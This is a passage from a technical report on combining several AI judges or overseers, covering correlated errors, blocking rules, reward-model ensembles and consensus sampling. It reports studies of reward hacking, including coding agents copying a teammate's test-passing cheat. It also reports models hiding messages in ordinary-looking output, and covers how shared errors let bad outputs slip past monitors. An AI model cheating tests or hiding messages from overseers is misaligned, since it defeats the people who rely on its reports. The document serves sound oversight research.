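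Accuracy alone can hide what changed, so the results should include, for each kind of answer, how many wrong answers the scheme corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong. Length also matters in free text, because shorter outputs contain fewer false statements. After adjusting for their method's shorter captions, Zhao and colleagues found that it produced 16.0 hallucinated words per 100, compared with 16.2 for beam search. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) therefore measures hallucination together with informativeness and general ability.

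A scheme is worth the extra computation only if it outperforms the strongest of these controls on new questions. If a control performs better, it is usually also the more practical choice, because a constant shift or greedy decoding needs only one run of the model.

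## Using several models to judge or oversee another

Having people check everything that language models write is too slow and expensive, so developers often use other models as judges, which grade answers, or as overseers, which object when they find a fault. If an overseer makes the same mistake as the model it checks, the two agree and nobody looks further. Adding another overseer helps only if it is right in cases where the others are wrong.

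### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured this overlap in a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

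The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a panel size. Suppose that the errors of k judges all have variance σ² and that every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For this panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five of the judges already provide 1.96 votes on average, and no number of judges with this correlation could provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

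Kohli also estimated how accurate the majority would be if the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. The table gives percent accuracy:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
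| Choosing the better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel matched its best member on the main test and did clearly worse than that member on the other three. Identifying the best member requires labelled questions, but so does checking whether a panel works.

Unanimous labels were less reliable than they would have been if the judges were independent. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the pairs in the main test, and that label was right for 90.9% of them. Unanimous labels from independent judges this accurate would be right about 99.99% of the time.

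More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes recovered little of the loss. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the result predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

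Some of the correlation comes from the task, because a judge that prefers the less popular reading of an ambiguous sentence counts as wrong. Ten human labels per pair, treated in the same way, are worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

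A larger panel did not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three sentence tasks and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When they measured how closely the panel's votes matched the full spread of human labels, the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. An effective number of votes therefore applies only to one task and one definition of error. It also does not determine a majority's accuracy, because groups with identical pairwise correlations can vote very differently, as Chen's example of two groups showed.

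### The earlier case for panels

Kohli's results seem to contradict *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which recommended a panel of three small models over GPT-4, the usual judge at the time. The judges compared answers with a reference answer. The table shows how well their verdicts matched those of human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

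| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli's explanation for the difference, that the earlier work compared panels with the average judge, is not quite right. The earlier results include every member, and the panel beat all of them on two of the three datasets, though its lead over the best member was at most 0.014. The three members were also similarly good on Natural Questions, and voting helped in Chen's tests when that was the case. In Kohli's second test, by contrast, the best judge was well ahead of the panel.

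The panel's larger lead over GPT-4 depended partly on the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Cost is a stronger argument for the panel, which was seven to eight times cheaper to run than GPT-4.

### How much confidence a panel justifies

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and nine judges each rate it correct with 80% confidence. Each verdict multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. If the judges were independent, the combined odds would be 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1. Using the effective number of votes, 2.18, as the exponent instead gives odds of about 20 to 1, or 95% confidence.

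The second figure is only a rough correction. The effective number of votes is derived from the variance of an average, which doesn't establish that it can replace the number of judges in a calculation of odds. For Kohli's main test, with three possible labels, judges who are right 68% of the time and errors that split evenly between the two wrong labels, the correction predicts that unanimous verdicts are right 92% of the time. The observed figure was 90.9%, though a match this close may be partly luck. A developer with labelled data can avoid the problem by counting how often the verdict was right for each split of votes, such as nine to zero or six to three.

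### False agreement between two overseers

Gorbett and colleagues studied the smallest panel, in which two models check the same claims. False agreement occurs when both accept a claim that is false. Its rate follows from the earlier formula for two models that are both wrong: the product of their error rates plus a part that grows with the error correlation ρ. An overseer's error rate here is the share of false claims that it accepts. When both error rates are 10%, the formula gives 1% + ρ × 9%. The table compares a few cases:

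| Error rate of each overseer | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.36 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

For two overseers with 10% error rates, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of false agreement by about one percentage point. Halving their error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it by more than two points.

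Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using five datasets. They read each model's verdict from its text output and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement, where both models accept a false claim, only fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The false agreement rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

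Accuracy also explains why probes did better than text. When both methods accepted the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for text and 9.1% for the first type of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from the product of the error rates, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison somewhat favours probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and the text verdicts were not.

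In these tests, both models judged claims from fixed datasets. An overseer that checks another model's own writing may share more of that model's errors, which the study did not measure.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

The formula requires error rates, which can't be calculated without labels. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove without labels that overseers share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and show the claims to each overseer separately. For example, an overseer that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two overseers each accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

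Suppose two overseers check 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, a false agreement rate of 10%. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the test shows that the rate is at least 6% without anyone knowing which claims are true. In the other four, at least one overseer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which, without labels, looks the same as a correct answer.

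How much the test detects depends on the overseers. It certified 71% to 98% of the false agreement between text verdicts, but mainly because the models tended to say yes to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the share to 30% to 78%. For probes, it was between 5% and 77%. A well-trained overseer rarely contradicts itself, so a result near zero does not show that two overseers rarely share errors. The guarantee fails if the opposite is worded so badly that both claims are true or both are false.

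### Judges favour models that resemble them

Developers often avoid using a model to judge its own answers, because models tend to rate their own output too highly. According to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a different model may have a similar bias if it resembles the one it judges. They measure resemblance as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

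Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities, averaged over many multiple-choice questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models give the correct option an average probability of 0.80 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.80² + 0.20² / 3 = 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. This measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, while an error correlation treats them as the same.

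Nine judge models marked free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher it scored, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, because the better models were also more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

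Shared errors could produce this result without any preference for a familiar style. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. The study is correlational, so it cannot separate the two explanations, but in both cases the remedy is to choose a judge whose mistakes differ from those of the models it grades.

Similarity also matters when one model supplies training labels for another. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion that had been fine-tuned for the task. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the results were:

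| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong model outperformed its teacher, and it gained more on tasks where the two had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

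The strong model trained on the weak model's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the weak model got right and the strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. It had apparently learned something from the weak model that the other strong model had not learned from correct labels. It also correctly answered 72% of the questions that the weak model got wrong and the other strong model got right, so it did not simply copy the weak model's mistakes.

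Dissimilar models to use as judges and teachers may become harder to find as models become more capable. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, consistent with the findings of Kim and colleagues. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

### How many objections should block an output

A panel of overseers can block an output when any member objects, when a majority objects, or only when every member objects. Each rule strikes a different balance between misses (bad outputs that pass) and false alarms (good outputs that the panel blocks).

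Suppose that each of three overseers misses 20% of bad outputs and objects to 10% of good ones. The table compares two cases with these error rates. In the first, the overseers' errors are independent. In the second, all three miss the same 10% of bad outputs and object to the same 5% of good ones, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Rule for blocking | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms, shared |
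|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Any objection | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| Majority of objections | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| Unanimous objection | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

Blocking an output when any overseer objects always gives the fewest misses, but it can't catch bad outputs that fool every overseer, however many there are. With shared errors, these make up 10% of bad outputs, and the three overseers already miss only slightly more than that. A fourth would catch almost nothing more and would add false alarms.

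When bad outputs are rare, blocking an output if any overseer objects stops many more good outputs for each additional bad one caught. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad and the errors are shared as above, one overseer catches 80 bad outputs and blocks 990 good ones. Blocking if any overseer objects catches 90 bad outputs and blocks about 1,900 good ones. People who review everything the panel blocks must therefore read over 90 more good outputs for each additional bad one. This may be worthwhile for code that controls a payment system, but probably not for spelling suggestions.

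Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the any-objection rule on database queries written by language models. To label each query reliably as right or wrong, they ran it on ten databases and compared its results with those of a query written by a person. They then formed every possible committee of one to six judges from the six models that wrote the best queries. A committee accepted a query only if every member approved it. Small committees of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were included.

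Blocking an output when a majority of the models object is reasonable if misses and false alarms are about equally harmful. Requiring all of them to object makes sense only when blocking a good output would do serious harm, for example if each block shuts down a service.

### Averaging the scores used in training

Developers also combine judges during training. A reward model scores responses by how much people would like them, and training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The language model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is the reward hacking described earlier. If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores makes reward hacking harder.

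Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested groups of five reward models. In some groups, the models shared their pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In others, the models also had different pretraining seeds. Models with different pretraining seeds were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about responses that a language model had optimized for one of them. Both kinds of group worked better than a single reward model, and the groups with different pretraining seeds worked best.

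Neither kind of ensemble ended reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock formats. Every reward model in the group had the same weakness, so the average had it too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that adding members removes independent errors, but that training still converges on whatever the average score favours, including any bias the members share.

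*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why the problem gets worse as the search for high scores becomes more thorough. When a system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, it also selects for errors that raise the score. If the error in this average has variance v and no unusually large extremes, the expected gap between the winner's score and its true quality is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant bias for that prompt.

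For judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, this limit is:

| Number of judges | Best of 32 responses | Best of 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited | 1.86 | 2.63 |

When half of the error variance is common to all judges, even an unlimited panel with 1,024 responses to choose from has the same limit as one judge with 32. In that case, a larger panel cannot make up for a much more thorough search.

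Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the response really were that good. Developers can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so they have to check quality in another way, such as by running code or asking people. That check also has to be accurate, because every mistake in a noisy measure of quality looks like an error that all the judges share.

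In an experiment on grade-school maths, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers from a small model. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, but this difference could be due to chance. The panel was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its chosen answers less. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging. The small model was right in only about 3% of its attempts, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

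### Consensus sampling

Some faults are impossible to find by reading an output. A model can hide a message in ordinary-looking text, for example, without changing how probable any output is overall. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that several models give to an answer instead of asking judges to inspect it. The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

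1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write a complete answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Average the s lowest probabilities and divide by the average of all k. Return the answer with that probability, or start the next round.

If no round returns an answer, the system abstains. Suppose that three models give an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, and that s is 2. The two lowest average 0.025 and all three average 0.15, so the system returns the answer with a probability of one in six. If only one model would ever write the answer, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the system never returns it. (With s = 1, the answers that the system returns follow the minimum rule for whole texts from the earlier comparison of combining rules.)

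Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", even an unwritten one, and regardless of how the other models behave.

The price is abstention, which depends on how far the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each possible answer and add these up over all answers. For three models of which two are safe, an overlap of 0.2 limits the chance of abstaining to 0.9^R. If the safe models have an average risk of 0.01%, the two limits are:

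| Maximum rounds R | Chance of abstaining, at most | Chance of an unsafe answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.20% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.40% |

In a small test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would have released one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none of them across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. This was an easy case, because the dishonest source gave its own pictures a probability of one and the other sources gave them a probability near zero.

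Long texts are much harder because two safe language models may word the same answer differently. Their overlap can then shrink exponentially with length, and the system may almost always abstain. The method suits short or tightly constrained outputs better, such as yes/no decisions and chemical formulas. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. After the last round, it flips a coin and, on one result, returns an answer it had rejected earlier.

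Consensus sampling does not protect against errors that all the models make. If the supposedly safe models often write the same insecure code, their average risk is high, so the guarantee is weak.

### Overseers that see one another's verdicts

In all the panels described so far, each judge votes without knowing how the others voted. If overseers share a log or a chat, one overseer's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose two overseers each miss 10% of bad outputs independently, so 1% get past both. If the second copies the first's verdict half of the time, 5.5% get past both. Each overseer still misses 10%, but the correlation between their errors has risen from 0 to 0.5.

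In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. Results varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

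The agents in these experiments were doing the work, not judging it, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy. A programmer who sees a working cheat can copy the method, whereas a wrong "pass" gives the next overseer no new method to copy. Given these results, though, it is risky to assume that models will judge independently after seeing what others accepted.

Some communication between agents reduced cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. It is sensible for overseers to record their verdicts separately before they share specific objections. If an overseer then changes its verdict, the developer should keep both versions, because only the first verdicts show how independent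 the panel is.

### Choosing overseers and deciding what people review

1. Collect outputs from the model that needs oversight and have people label them, or use an exact test such as running the code. Include enough bad outputs to measure misses. If only 1% of ordinary outputs are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten, so the developer will have to look for more or create them.
2. Run each candidate overseer separately on these outputs. Record its misses, its false alarms and which bad outputs it passes.
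3. Start with the best single overseer. For each other candidate, count how many of the remaining misses it catches and how many false alarms it adds. A weaker model that catches different faults can be a better second choice than a strong one that repeats the first one's verdicts. For panels of five or seven judges, Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the most accurate members with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd, and the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Gains this small need checking on fresh data.
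4. Choose the rule for blocking from the cost of a miss and the cost of a review. Stop adding overseers when the next one's extra catches no longer justify its extra false alarms.
5. Test the complete panel against the best single overseer on outputs that played no part in the selection. Use the same test to measure how often each split of votes is right.
6. Where the outputs contain claims with clear opposites, run the label-free test regularly during use. A rising rate of shared contradictions means that the panel needs new labels. Repeat the whole procedure when any of the models changes.

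People should review the cases in which the overseers disagree, but this can take a lot of time and still miss errors. In Kohli's main test, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Reviewing all 681 would have exposed about 250 of the majority's 280 errors and missed the other 29, on which the judges were unanimous.

Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on outputs that every overseer passed, starting with those that at least one overseer was unsure about. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. In the least confident tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall.

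People should spend the rest of their reviewing time on a random sample, because the overseers can all be confident and wrong. If people find no faults in 1,000 randomly chosen outputs that the panel passed, the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.4%, as the earlier table of intervals showed. A service that passes a million outputs a day could then be passing up to 4,000 bad ones, so the sample size should depend on how much harm a single bad output can do.
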